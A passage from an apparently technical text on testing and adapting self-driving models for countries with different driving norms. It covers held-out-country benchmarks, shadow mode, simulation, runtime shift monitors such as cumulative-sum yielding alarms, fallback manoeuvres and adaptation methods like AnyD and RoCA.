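Comparing recordings can show that two countries differ, but not how much the difference affects a model. To measure that effect, a developer can train a model without data from one country, then test it on data from that country. *CityGen* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, in which models are trained on the Singapore scenes in nuScenes and tested on the Boston scenes for detection, scene labelling and planning. Training a second model of the same design on data from both cities gives a rough estimate of how well it can perform with local data. The local training streets must be separate from the test streets, or memorised locations could inflate the second model's score.

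The developer should count complete failures as well as average the scores. Poh and colleagues found that most of the drop in score on streets absent from the training data came from scenes that scored zero. The version of DiffusionDrive trained without these streets scored zero in 10.6% of scenes, compared with 5.4% for the version whose training data often included them. The two versions' average scores in the remaining scenes differed by only 1.4 points.

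Average path error can be misleading. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, a planner trained in Boston had nearly the same path error in two Singapore districts, but its collision rates there were 0.45% and 0.10%, compared with 0.01% in Boston. The planner would have met a requirement to keep its collision rate below 1% in all three places, although collisions were at least ten times as frequent in Singapore as in Boston.

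Li and colleagues tested their planner on three unfamiliar maps in Japan, measuring the greatest sideways distance between the planned path and the line of the starting lane. A parked car would get a perfect score on this measure, and two methods for adapting the planner scored well with plans that hardly moved or barely depended on the scene. In a separate test on nuPlan, extra training on three cities improved the measure in each held-out city but made closed-loop driving worse. A developer can catch such errors by also scoring a car that stays still and by requiring progress.

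#### ScenePilot-4K

Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the China-trained vision-language model discussed earlier. The dataset, ScenePilot-4K, published in January 2026, contains 3,847 hours of online driving video from 63 countries and regions. They trained the model on 200,000 samples from China and tested it on 100,000 from each of the four foreign regions.

The researchers conclude that planning degraded more than scene description, and that the choice of manoeuvre degraded most. The China-trained model scored 85 to 87 out of 100 for scene understanding, close to the 89 of the model trained on all regions, but its manoeuvre accuracy was only 12% to 13%. In another test, a model trained only on countries that drive on the right scored 89 for scene understanding in countries that drive on the left, but chose the recorded manoeuvre in only 11% of cases.

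These manoeuvre scores may be little better than guessing. The labels include three kinds of speed change and three directions, so if the model has to get both right, random guesses would be correct about 11% of the time. The threshold for labelling a car as accelerating or decelerating is also only 0.15 m/s², which changes its speed by less than 2 km/h over three seconds. Software estimated the movements from video at two frames per second, so some labels may reflect measurement error rather than a driver's decision. The results suggest that describing a foreign street is easier than choosing what to do there, but they are weak evidence about driving norms.

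The number of countries in the data also limits what a held-out test can establish. Testing on 100,000 samples from one country gives a precise score for that country, but only one example of how the model performs after a move. A developer with data from five countries could hold out each in turn and get five such examples. If the drop in score ranged from 2 to 30 points, the average would be a poor guide to the drop in a sixth country.

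### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a local person drives a car running the full software, which makes forecasts and plans but controls nothing. The developer compares the forecasts with what other road users did and the plans with what the driver did. This tests the actual sensors on local roads without exposing anyone to the planner's mistakes.

Forecasts of yielding are easy to check. In the earlier merging example, the predictor forecasts that 90 of 100 drivers will yield, with a standard deviation of √(100 · 0.9 · 0.1) = 3. Only 60 yield, which is ten standard deviations below the forecast, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

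When comparing the planner's choices with the driver's, the developer should count two kinds of disagreement separately. A planner that would have gone where the driver waited may be too aggressive, and one that would have waited where the driver went may freeze. If both errors are equally common, they cancel out, and the planner's overall rate of going matches the driver's.

The local driver's choices also bias the results, because the recording doesn't show whether anyone would have yielded when the local driver waited. Suppose that 60% of drivers would yield if a car tried to merge at every opportunity. An experienced local driver may try only when the other car is already slowing, and 85% of drivers might yield in those cases. A planner that relied on the 85% figure but tried at other moments would be refused far more than 15% of the time.

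Shadow mode also cannot show what would have happened if the car had followed the software's plan instead of the driver's. If the software would have edged into a stream of motorcycles while the driver waited, there is no record of how the riders would have responded. Shadow mode does not test how local people treat a car they recognise as automated, either.

### Simulation with local road users

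Because replayed traffic cannot react to the planner, a closed-loop simulation needs models of local road users that do.

A developer can fit these models to one part of the local recordings and check them against the rest. The check should include behaviour that the fit did not use directly. A car-following formula can reproduce vehicles' positions fairly well and still get the yielding rate wrong, because most of the recording contains no yielding. Lu and colleagues designed their highway models to fit a new country with little local data. Those models could help where recordings are scarce, but highway driving provides little information about junctions.

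Fitting a model takes more encounters than detecting a shift. If drivers yield in about 60% of 29 encounters, the 95% confidence interval for the yield rate runs from about 42% to 78%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way takes about 369 independent encounters. Until the developer has that many, it can run the simulation at several yield rates within the interval. If the planner crosses safely when 70% of drivers yield but often collides when 50% do, the launch should wait for more data or a more robust planner.

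#### A pedestrian model for different yielding norms

In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) built a simulated pedestrian that can stop, walk, run or step back. It estimates the vehicles' movements from imprecise observations and makes a new decision every 0.3 seconds. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 40 for crossing, a penalty of 120 for being hit and smaller penalties for delay and near misses.

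The model reproduces several habits of real pedestrians, such as accepting shorter gaps in traffic after waiting longer. The researchers then tested it on a new map with similar traffic and trained it further there.

| Setting | Crossed (%) | Did not cross (%) | Hit by a vehicle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 82.3 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| New map, without further training | 82.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| New map, after further training | 86.3 | 5.5 | 8.2 |

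In a separate experiment, the pedestrian hesitated, ran and turned back less often after being retrained in traffic where vehicles yielded more. The paper describes and charts these changes but gives no exact rates in the text. Traffic was also slower and lighter, so the effect of yielding alone is unclear. A developer moving to a country where vehicles yield less would need to retrain the pedestrian for that traffic instead.

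The pedestrian model does not yet represent pedestrians in a particular country. The researchers mainly compared its behaviour with general patterns from earlier studies and did not calibrate it to a large set of recordings. Its collision rate is far above that of real pedestrians, though below the 23.3% of CARLA's standard simulated pedestrian. If a planner hits this pedestrian in a simulation, the fault may lie with the planner or with the pedestrian model.

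#### Simulated drivers with foreign habits

Simulated drivers reused from the source country can continue to follow its driving norms in the new one. In one example from Wang and colleagues' study of new cities, a policy trained in Singapore controlled four vehicles on a Boston road. It kept to the left, and two of the vehicles collided head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three had collided and none had reached its goal.

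Driving on the wrong side is easy to notice, and not every policy does it. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that a policy trained by self-play on American maps scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for one whose training included Singapore. The American-trained policy seems to have learned to follow the lanes it was placed on instead of always keeping right. A wrong yielding rate would be harder to notice. If simulated drivers learned to yield in 90% of merges and the local rate is 60%, the test would be far too easy even if every vehicle stayed on the correct side.

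#### Paired routes

Testing a model in a country left out of its training data changes the roads, vehicles and drivers together. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) shows how a simulation can change one thing at a time. The benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains an unfamiliar element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a completely blocked road.

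Across seven learned driving models, the unfamiliar element reduced the success rate by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar route. SimLingo, which combines vision and language, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. The team also wrote a rule-based driver for these scenarios and gave it exact information from the simulator. Its success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, which shows that nearly all the routes were solvable.

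The largest losses came from routes that required new behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road or following pedestrians walking in the lane. The four best models' scores, which combine driving quality and success, fell by an average of 53.6% on these routes. They fell by only 7.2% on routes where the models had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. PlanT 2.0 received exact object positions and still drove into blocked roads, so better perception would not have prevented these failures.

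One pair of routes comes close to testing a norm shift. On the familiar route, an emergency vehicle takes the ego vehicle's right of way. On the other, an ordinary car does the same, and both SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often there. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate this behavior only with emergency vehicles. That would be dangerous in a country where ordinary drivers often take the right of way from others.

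Developers could use Fail2Drive's design to study driving norms, although Fail2Drive itself does not compare countries. They could run a left turn twice in CARLA with identical roads, vehicles and starting positions, lowering only the share of oncoming drivers who yield, from 90% to 60%. Any consistent difference in collisions or waiting time would then come from the yielding rate, though results from CARLA may not carry over to real roads.

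### Driving with a safety driver

In a safety-driver test, the planner controls the car on public roads while a trained person stands ready to take over. This is the first test in which local people respond to the planner's own decisions, so it can reveal that riders cut in whenever the car leaves a normal gap, or that drivers behind are surprised when it stops at an amber light. It also exposes those people to risk, so it should follow the tests described above and begin on simple routes at quiet times.

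Interventions are an imperfect measure of safety. A safety driver from the source country may brake for gaps that a local driver considers normal, which makes the planner look worse than it is. A driver who has become used to the system may react late, which makes the planner look better than it is. The developer can simulate what would have happened without each intervention, but the result depends on how the simulated road users behave.

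Crashes are too rare to measure quickly. If the true rate is λ crashes per million kilometres, the probability of driving d million kilometres without a crash is

P(no crash) = e^(−λd).

To show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below one per million kilometres, the developer needs about 3 million kilometres of driving without a crash, because e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. Ten cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day would need just over four years to cover that distance. A single crash would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million kilometres. A major software update also weakens the evidence, because a different planner drove the earlier kilometres.

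An afternoon may therefore be enough to detect a norm shift, such as a fall in yielding from 90% to 60%, but years of test driving may not establish how many crashes it causes. Basing the launch decision on crash statistics alone would either take too long or put passengers and bystanders at risk to collect the data.

Near misses happen more often than crashes, so they can give an earlier warning. If the car has one near miss per 1,000 kilometres at home and two in the target country, detecting the difference with the same significance and power as before takes about 24,000 kilometres of driving in each country. Detecting a rise from one to two crashes per million kilometres takes about 24 million kilometres in each.

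### Pass marks that depend on the place

What counts as a near miss can vary by place. A motorcycle passing half a metre from the car might be alarming in one city and ordinary in another. With the source country's threshold, routine riding will constantly register as near misses. But if the developer lowers the threshold until local traffic rarely triggers it, the test may no longer detect dangerous driving.

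Some pass marks also depend on the map. *TerraZero* reports that its off-road measure flagged recorded human drivers in Boston and Pittsburgh several times as often as elsewhere, because of how the converted maps drew the road edges. A planner could fail there without leaving the road. The thresholds that Canevaro and colleagues had to relax for German streets raise the same problem.

Developers can look for errors in the test measures by scoring recorded local drivers before they score the planner. If careful local drivers often fail a measure, developers should review it. But local drivers' scores should not set every pass mark. If local drivers have five crashes per million kilometres and drivers in the source country have one, a planner that matches local drivers would crash five times as often as a typical driver in the source country. Developers can adjust the pass marks for gaps and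 sideways distances to suit local traffic while keeping a fixed limit on injuries.

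## Monitoring for the shift while the vehicle drives

Tests before deployment cover only some streets and some weeks. A runtime monitor is software that checks during every drive whether the driving model's outputs are still reliable. The same monitor can run in trials with a safety driver and later in driverless service. A false alarm in a trial gives an engineer one more recording to review, but in service it may stop the vehicle in traffic.

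Some monitors measure how far the input differs from the training data, some measure how much several models disagree about the same scene, and others compare forecasts with what road users then did.

### Unfamiliar input

An input monitor gives each scene a novelty score. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested a common design on VAD, an end-to-end planner, using nuScenes recordings. They fitted a probability distribution to the internal features that VAD computes from camera images in the training data, and treated a low probability as a sign of novelty. A frame counted as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it caused a collision that the human's path did not. About 31% of frames failed.

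The novelty scores hardly predicted these failures. The team measured the probability that a monitor gives a failed frame a higher score than a successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. Novelty achieved 0.50 with camera features and 0.53 with features from a bird's-eye view. It was more useful for LaneSegNet, a model that draws a lane map, where the best result was 0.73. One plausible reason for the difference is that a familiar-looking junction can be harder to drive through than a strange-looking street.

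A small network trained on labelled failures predicted VAD's errors much better, scoring 0.90. It received only the car's own motion, the route command and the planned path. Discarding the 20% of frames it rated riskiest lowered the failure rate among the rest from 31% to 17%. Part of this success is unsurprising because the network receives the path whose error it predicts. The score fell to 0.70 when Advani and colleagues changed the task to predicting whether the path would come within a metre of another road user.

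That network would also miss a norm shift, because it receives no information about other drivers. If fewer drivers yield to a merging car, the network still has the same inputs at the start of the merge and produces the same risk score.

An input monitor can still warn of an unfamiliar vehicle or a dirty camera lens. In a new country, however, the signs and shop fronts may set it off on almost every street. Adding local images to the monitor's reference data could stop these alarms, but it wouldn't make the planner's assumptions about yielding more accurate.

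### Robust imitative planning

Filos and colleagues developed robust imitative planning in 2020 to detect unfamiliar scenes and choose safer plans in them. The method trains several copies of the imitation model q(y|x; θ), each with different random starting parameters and a different random resample of the recorded drives. The copies give a plan similar scores in scenes like those in the recordings, but their scores tend to differ in unfamiliar scenes because the training data constrain them less there.

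The score of plan y under copy k is its log-likelihood, log q(y|x; θ_k). The method uses the variance of these scores as its sign of distribution shift:

u(y) = Var_k [ log q(y|x; θ_k) ].

It then selects the plan whose lowest score is highest:

y* = arg max_y min_k log q(y|x; θ_k).

When the car has a destination, the full formula adds a term that favours plans that end near it. The planner starts with a rough path and adjusts it repeatedly to raise the lowest score. Choosing from a fixed library of paths worked noticeably worse in unfamiliar scenes.

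The table gives invented scores for two plans at a roundabout.

| Plan | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter now | −1 | −1 | −7 | −3 | −7 | 8.0 |
| Wait at the line | −3 | −4 | −5 | −4 | −5 | 0.7 |

Copies 1 and 2 rate entering highly, but copy 3 gives it a likelihood about 400 times lower (e⁶). A planner that uses the highest score or the average would enter. A planner that uses the worst score would wait, because the lowest score for waiting is −5 and the lowest for entering is −7. The high variance in the scores for entering also signals that the scene may be unfamiliar.

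#### Results on CARNOVEL and nuScenes

Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, to test how well planners detect distribution shift and recover from it. The planners learned from a rule-based autopilot in one simulated town, then drove in situations missing from that town, including roundabouts, hills and non-right-angled turns. A trial succeeded if the car reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation.

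| Planner | Unusual turns (% success) | Hills (% success) | Roundabouts (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating | 0 | 50 | 8 |
| Deep Imitative Model (a single model) | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Several copies, highest score | 69 | 75 | 6 |
| Several copies, average score | 84 | 98 | 38 |
| Several copies, lowest score | 87 | 88 | 42 |

Learning by Cheating had solved an earlier CARLA benchmark with almost 100% success. A version that received exact information from the simulator, and so made no perception errors, failed every roundabout trial. The worst-case rule doubled the single model's success rate at roundabouts but still failed in more than half the trials. It also reduced infractions less consistently than its success rate suggests. On hills it had far fewer infractions per kilometre than the single model, but in unusual turns the two rates were close and the uncertainty was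 large.

The team collected 50 scenes per method that led to a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. The variance between copies was a useful warning, but the single model's own likelihood was not. The main paper gives no false-alarm rate. The team set the alarm threshold to allow a chosen share of missed failures, which does not by itself limit false alarms.

On nuScenes, switching from the single model to the worst-case rule reduced the final error of the planned path from 8.22 to 7.45 metres in Boston and from 8.91 to 8.09 metres in Singapore. The test was open-loop and used a standard split of the data. The team could not control which scenes were unfamiliar, so it did not use nuScenes to test detection.

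Robust imitative planning is now mainly of historical interest as a monitor, partly because running several models takes a lot of computation. In timings published in 2025, an ensemble took 38.7 milliseconds per step, compared with 5.1 for a monitor that tracks a single predictor's errors. The new situations in CARNOVEL also differed in road layout, so the benchmark did not test a change in how other drivers behave.

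### When every model has learned the same norm

Models trained on the same recordings can agree on the same wrong yielding rate, so the variance between them stays low. In the merging example from the section on prediction, 90% of drivers yield at home and 60% in the target country. If five copies estimate the rate at between 88% and 92%, the worst-case rule doesn't help much either, because even the lowest estimate is 28 percentage points too high.

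Collecting more data at home can make the copies agree more closely on the wrong rate. The rate is 90% at home and 60% in the target country. An estimate of the home rate from 100 independent merges has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and one from 10,000 merges has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

A model's prediction errors may rise with little visible change in the scene. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that prediction errors alternate between a low and a high level in recordings from Beijing, American highways, Boston and Singapore. In an example sequence, the number of road users, their speeds and the appearance of the map hardly changed when the error switched levels. These switches occurred within familiar traffic, but a norm shift could be just as hard to detect from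 appearance.

### Prediction error

A prediction-error monitor compares each forecast with what the road user did over the next few seconds. The car's own sensors record the outcome, so nobody has to label it. This makes prediction error the most direct signal of a norm shift, although poor perception can also cause forecasting errors. If forecasts get worse while the input monitor detects nothing unusual, a norm shift becomes more likely.

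One large error proves little, since drivers are sometimes unpredictable at home too. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore used a cumulative sum, which adds up evidence over time. Let f(e) be the probability density of an error e in familiar traffic and g(e) its density after the shift. The sum starts at zero, and each new error changes it to

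W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ln[g(e_t) / f(e_t)]).

Errors more common after the shift raise the sum, and errors more common in familiar traffic lower it. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. In one demonstration with b = 7, the team began altering a vehicle's track at step 490, and the alarm came 14 steps later.

The researchers also compared methods at the same average time between false alarms. On the Beijing recordings, the cumulative sum took 3 steps to detect the change when the monitor had full descriptions of f and g, and 8 steps when it had only their averages and variances. A test that compared each error with the recent average took 15 steps.

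#### False-alarm rates in 2025 and 2026

A single error threshold can be too sensitive in a busy city centre and too slow to react on a motorway. The 2025 monitor by Guo and Su estimates whether the current error level is low or high, then uses a threshold for that level. It detected a shift after 8.2 steps when it was given the distribution of post-shift errors, and after 12.4 steps when it was not. The false-alarm rate was about 0.035 in both cases.

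The paper defines this rate as one divided by the average number of steps between false alarms, so 0.035 would mean one about every 29 steps, or every 14 seconds at two steps per second. In another experiment with simulated sequences, the averages were between about 2,200 and 3,000 steps, or 19 to 25 minutes at the same step rate, with similar detection delays. A driverless car could not reasonably stop for false alarms at either rate.

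Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, warn that forecasts can look plausible, with no increase in estimated uncertainty, even when their accuracy drops sharply. Their newer monitor groups errors into blocks of 50 and compares pairs of successive errors with those in the training data, so it can react to changes in how often errors switch between levels as well as changes in their size. The table gives the share of normal cases that each method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to detect 95% of shifted cases.

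| Monitor | American highways (%) | Boston and Singapore (%) | Dense Beijing traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of individual errors | 62 | 71 | 78 |
| Standard cumulative sum | 44 | 52 | 61 |
| 2025 monitor with two error levels | 36 | 43 | 51 |
| 2026 monitor with pairs of errors | 24 | 31 | 39 |

The 2026 monitor is a clear improvement, but it still wrongly flags almost two in five normal cases in the densest traffic. Errors also switch levels far more often in that traffic. The estimated probability that they switch from one step to the next was 0.15 for cars following each other on a highway and 0.88 at junctions without signals.

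All three studies created their shifts by altering recorded tracks, so they don't measure performance in a new country. In the 2026 study, displacements of about half a metre raised the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. A norm shift may raise the average much less. In the earlier merging example, the average rose by only 0.06 metres. A developer who wants to detect a change in yielding should therefore monitor yielding directly.

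### A cumulative-sum alarm for yielding

For yielding, the monitor needs only one observation per merge, which is whether the other driver yielded or refused. The cumulative sum then changes by

- ln(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ +1.39 after a refusal
- ln(0.6 / 0.9) ≈ −0.41 after a yield.

A refusal raises the sum because it is four times as likely in the target country as at home. Suppose the first six drivers yield, refuse, refuse, yield, refuse and refuse. The sum stays at 0 after the first yield, then goes to 1.39, 2.77, 2.37, 3.75 and 5.14. With a threshold of 5, the alarm comes at the sixth encounter.

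Most sequences take longer. At the target country's yielding rate, the average change per encounter is

0.4 · 1.39 − 0.6 · 0.41 ≈ +0.31,

so the sum reaches 5 after roughly 16 encounters. At home, the average change is −0.23, which keeps the sum close to zero.

Resetting the sum to zero matters because the monitor may have run at home for a long time. Without the reset, 1,000 encounters at home would take the sum to about −226. After the move, the sum would take more than 700 further encounters to get back to zero.

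#### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. The theorem that Guo and colleagues use implies an average of at least e^b encounters between false alarms. The next table assumes 20 suitable merges an hour, as in the earlier test calculations.

| Threshold | Average encounters before detection | Average encounters between false alarms | Hours between false alarms |
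|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | at least 20 | at least 1 |
| 5 | 16 | at least 148 | at least 7.4 |
| 7 | 22 | at least 1,097 | at least 55 |
| 10 | 32 | at least 22,026 | at least 1,101 |

Raising the threshold by 1 delays detection by only about three encounters but multiplies the guaranteed interval between false alarms by 2.7. A threshold of 3 may be acceptable in a trial, where an engineer can review an alarm every hour. In service, 100 cars each driving ten hours a day could have up to 135 false alarms a day with a threshold of 5. A threshold of 10 would reduce this to at most about one.

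The cars could also add their encounters to a shared sum. Together they would meet 2,000 merges an hour, so even with a threshold of 15 they would detect the shift in about a minute and a half. False alarms would be at least 163 days apart on average. But a citywide sum could miss a change in one district, so the developer should also keep a separate sum for each district.

These guarantees assume independent encounters. If one refusal makes the next more likely, as in a tightly packed queue, false alarms will be more frequent. A different mix of vehicles can also cause false alarms, so the monitor should use the predictor's probability for each encounter instead of 90% for all.

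The developer must also choose which shift to look for, since the target rate is usually unknown. If the true yielding rate is 80%, the sum designed for 60% falls by an average of 0.05 per encounter and may not raise an alarm for a long time. A sum designed for 80% rises by an average of 0.04 per encounter at that rate and reaches the alarm threshold of 5 after about 113 encounters. If the true rate is 60%, it takes about 24 encounters, compared with 16 for the sum designed for 60%. Designing the monitor for the smallest change that matters is therefore safer. Guo and colleagues found the same in their tests. A monitor designed for a shift of 1 detected a shift of 2.5, but monitors designed for shifts of 5 and 10 did not.

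A planner that waits for a completely clear gap rarely gives anyone a chance to yield or refuse, so the sum hardly changes even if the planner is failing badly. To cover this case, the developer can monitor waiting times and run a second sum to detect when drivers yield more often than forecast.

Even a well-designed alarm goes off only after several refusals. By the sixteenth encounter, the car will have met six or seven on average, and any of them could have caused a collision. The planner therefore needs enough margin to avoid a collision at each refusal. It is also better for the alarm to first go off in shadow mode or with a safety driver than in a driverless car carrying passengers.

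### What the vehicle should do after an alarm

An alarm about one planned path may require action within a second. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system for closed-loop driving, handles such cases with a verifier that checks the main planner's proposals against safety criteria and a separate recovery planner that takes over if none passes. After a norm shift, the verifier can still fail if it uses forecasts from the source country, because it may approve an unsafe merge that the planner proposes.

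The yielding alarm is different because it concerns an assumption that has been wrong over many encounters, so the car usually has time to finish its current manoeuvre and choose where to respond. Its options depend on who is available to help.

Slowing down gives the car more time and reduces the harm in a crash. Braking at 4 m/s², a car needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 4.5 metres from 6 m/s. But a much slower car encourages others to overtake, and slowing down does not correct the forecast. A more precise response is to avoid manoeuvres that depend on yielding, for example by taking a longer route with signal-controlled turns.

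**Calling a remote operator** can help when a stationary car needs someone to interpret the scene, but not when a motorcycle is one second away. A norm shift also affects every car in the city, so many may need help at once. If 100 cars each made 20 merges an hour and needed one minute of help per merge, an average of 33 operators would be busy.

**Handing over to a person in the car** is the response Guo and colleagues envisage, and robust imitative planning can also prompt the human driver to take control. This isn't possible in a driverless taxi. A local driver may handle the situation well because they know the local habits that the planner lacks. However, a person who has been looking away needs time to understand the traffic, so the car should request the handover before it enters a difficult junction.

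The usual last resort is to stop, but this minimal-risk manoeuvre can be hazardous in dense mixed traffic. In the earlier braking example, a motorcyclist who follows at the median Chennai gap and reacts one second late has too little room to stop behind the car. Guo and colleagues illustrate a similar danger, in which a wrong forecast makes an automated car brake suddenly and risk a rear-end collision.

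Pulling over is not necessarily safer. Ali and colleagues found that two-wheelers in Delhi and Noida tend to ride near the kerb, so a car moving to the roadside may have to cross their path. It would then rely on riders to make room, although the alarm has just shown that it can't reliably predict when others will yield. If the car stops in its lane instead, others have to steer around it and may move into oncoming traffic. A ten-minute stop in a lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour affects 200 of them. The stationary car may also hide people who are crossing.

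A car that can still detect nearby vehicles reliably may be safer driving slowly to a side road or car park than stopping immediately. At 3 m/s, it would cover 200 metres in just over a minute. If the sensors or brakes have failed, an immediate stop may still be the least dangerous choice. The developer should find suitable stopping places before the service opens and test whether the car can reach them in local traffic.

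The alarm threshold should also depend on how much the response disrupts the trip. The yielding monitor could stop the car from attempting negotiated merges when the sum reaches 3, and end the trip at the next safe stopping place when it reaches 10. Guo and colleagues propose developing such a system with several alarm levels. It is still unclear how well a car could act on these alarms, since Guo and Su also leave connecting their monitor to the planner's fallback for future work.

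### Withdrawing the service after a permanent shift

Fallback manoeuvres suit temporary problems, such as a broken traffic light or a street festival. The 2025 monitor by Guo and Su resets its sums to zero after an alarm so that it can detect another episode later in the same drive. If 60% is the normal yielding rate in the new city, the next episode begins as soon as the sums are reset.

With a threshold of 5 and 20 merges an hour, each car would raise an alarm about every 48 minutes. Over a ten-hour day, that is about 12 alarms per car, compared with an average of at most 1.3 false alarms at the home yielding rate. If every alarm led to a stop, 100 cars would make about 1,200 stops a day, each with some risk to passengers and people nearby.

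Repeated alarms in different places and on different days are strong evidence that the shift is permanent. The company should then withdraw the driverless service instead of letting each car continue until its next fallback. If the alarms are confined to certain areas, times of day or manoeuvres that the cars can reliably avoid, the company can limit the withdrawal to those. The cars can continue to collect data with human drivers while engineers change the model, as the next section describes.

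Before passengers return, the developer should test the revised forecasts on encounters not used to change the model. If the revised predictor forecasts that 60% of drivers will yield, the monitor should treat 60% as normal and check for a further fall, perhaps to 40%. If the developer only raised the old threshold until the alarms stopped, the planner would still be using the same wrong forecast.

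## Adapting a driving model to a new country

A developer's options for adapting a model depend on what information is available from the target country. Local recordings show both the roads and what people do on them. A map is cheaper but shows only the roads. The live sensor stream costs little extra once a car is driving and shows how other people behave, but it includes no example of what a driverless car should have done. The traffic code, which LLaDA uses, doesn't show how many drivers obey it. Adapting the model with any of these sources produces a different model, so the developer has to repeat the tests described earlier.

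### One model with the location as an input

The most direct method is fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on local recordings. A company that fine-tunes a separate model for each country must maintain many models. If it trains one model on all the recordings without including the location as an input, the model learns an average norm, like the 75% yielding rate in the earlier two-country example.

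*Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents AnyD, a single imitation model that receives the location along with the camera image, speed and route command. One of the paper's examples is the "Pittsburgh left", a local habit in which a driver turning left goes before oncoming traffic when the light turns green. A model trained elsewhere would accelerate on green and then have to brake for the turning car.

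AnyD first converts the image into 512 feature channels, which respond to different visual patterns. For each location, it also stores a list of 512 numbers that it learns in training. An attention module combines this list with the image features to produce a weight for each channel:

adjusted channel = weight(image, location) · original channel.

The planner uses the adjusted channels to compute a path for the next 2.5 seconds. The same green light and oncoming car can therefore lead to different plans in Pittsburgh and San Francisco, although nearly all of the network is the same for both cities.

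Turns are rare in driving data, and some cities have far fewer recordings than others, so Zhu and colleagues add two terms to the training objective. The first makes the model compute a path for every possible route command and penalises paths for wrong commands that are close to the recorded path. The second encourages the attention module to treat scenes from the same city alike and distinguish them from scenes in other cities.

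The team combined three public datasets covering 11 locations. AnyD did over 14% better than comparable imitation models in open-loop tests and 30% better in closed-loop tests in CARLA. The closed-loop result is weaker evidence about real driving norms because it depends on how CARLA's simulated traffic behaves.

AnyD has no list of numbers for a country outside its training data. A developer could use the list from a similar place, but this would also carry over that place's norms. Learning a new list requires local recordings. Zhu and colleagues also trained AnyD without collecting the raw recordings in one place and, somewhat surprisingly, got better results than with central training. This could help a company in a country that restricts exports of driving data, if the law allows the company to export what the model has learned.

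### Selecting the most useful local recordings

*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) is designed to reduce the local data that a planner needs. It gives an existing end-to-end planner a library of 7,168 reference situations, each paired with a path that a human drove. For a new scene, it infers a path from similar situations in the library. It also computes a variance, which is high when the library contains little that resembles the scene.

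With a single reference situation and no measurement noise, the variance is

σ² = 1 − k²,

where k is the similarity between the new scene and the reference, from 0 to 1. A similarity of 0.9 gives a variance of 0.19, and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.96. RoCA selects the local samples with the highest variance for further training.

The table shows open-loop results for SparseDrive after training in Boston and testing in Singapore.

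| Method | Singapore data used | Path error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | None | 0.904 | 0.174 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Random 5% | 0.891 | 0.198 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Random 15% | 0.823 | 0.185 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | All | 0.544 | 0.114 |
| RoCA | None | 0.791 | 0.154 |
| RoCA | Random 15% | 0.633 | 0.126 |
| RoCA | Selected 5% | 0.673 | 0.135 |
| RoCA | Selected 15% | 0.561 | 0.102 |
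| RoCA | All | 0.492 | 0.096 |

With 15% of the data, selected by variance, RoCA reduced path error by 83% as much as it did with all the data. About a third of that reduction came from RoCA's training in Boston alone. Selection also helped, since a selected 10% of the data gave a lower path error (0.604 metres) than a random 15%.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a small random sample brought the planned paths slightly closer to those of local drivers, but the collision rate also rose. Collisions are so rare in this test that the increase may be due to chance. Even so, a little local data may not always be better than none.

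Selection saves labelling and computing time but not driving time, because someone has to record all the scenes before RoCA can choose among them. It can also miss a norm shift, because the variance depends only on how much a scene resembles the library, not on what happened next. A familiar-looking merge where the other driver refuses to yield gets a low variance, so RoCA will probably leave it out. To find such cases, a developer could also select the recordings where the original model's forecasts were most wrong.

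RoCA can also train without the local driver's path, by using the path it infers from its library as the correct answer. This reduced the path error to 0.711 metres. However, RoCA learned its library in Boston, so this version can adapt to the look of Singapore's streets while still copying Boston drivers.

In 2025, Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving software, published an account of driving in 500 cities. According to the summary by Wang and colleagues, large models can drive without local training in cities close enough to their training data, but they need local demonstrations where traffic patterns are distinctly different. The evidence on the 500 cities comes from Wayve itself. A developer would need to know what "close enough" means to budget for a new country, but the summary does not define it.

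### Retraining on a map

NOMAD, a method proposed by Wang and colleagues, adapts their Boston imitation planner to Singapore without local demonstrations. It uses a lane-level map, speed limits and an estimate of traffic density. A simple program places vehicles on the map and gives each a starting speed and a destination along the lanes. The team made eight such scenarios for each of 3,200 map sections, 25,600 in total.

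The Boston planner then continues its training by self-play in these scenarios, with the simple reward described earlier. Training maximises

J(θ) = R(θ) − λ · average KL( π₀(· | o) ‖ π_θ(· | o) ).

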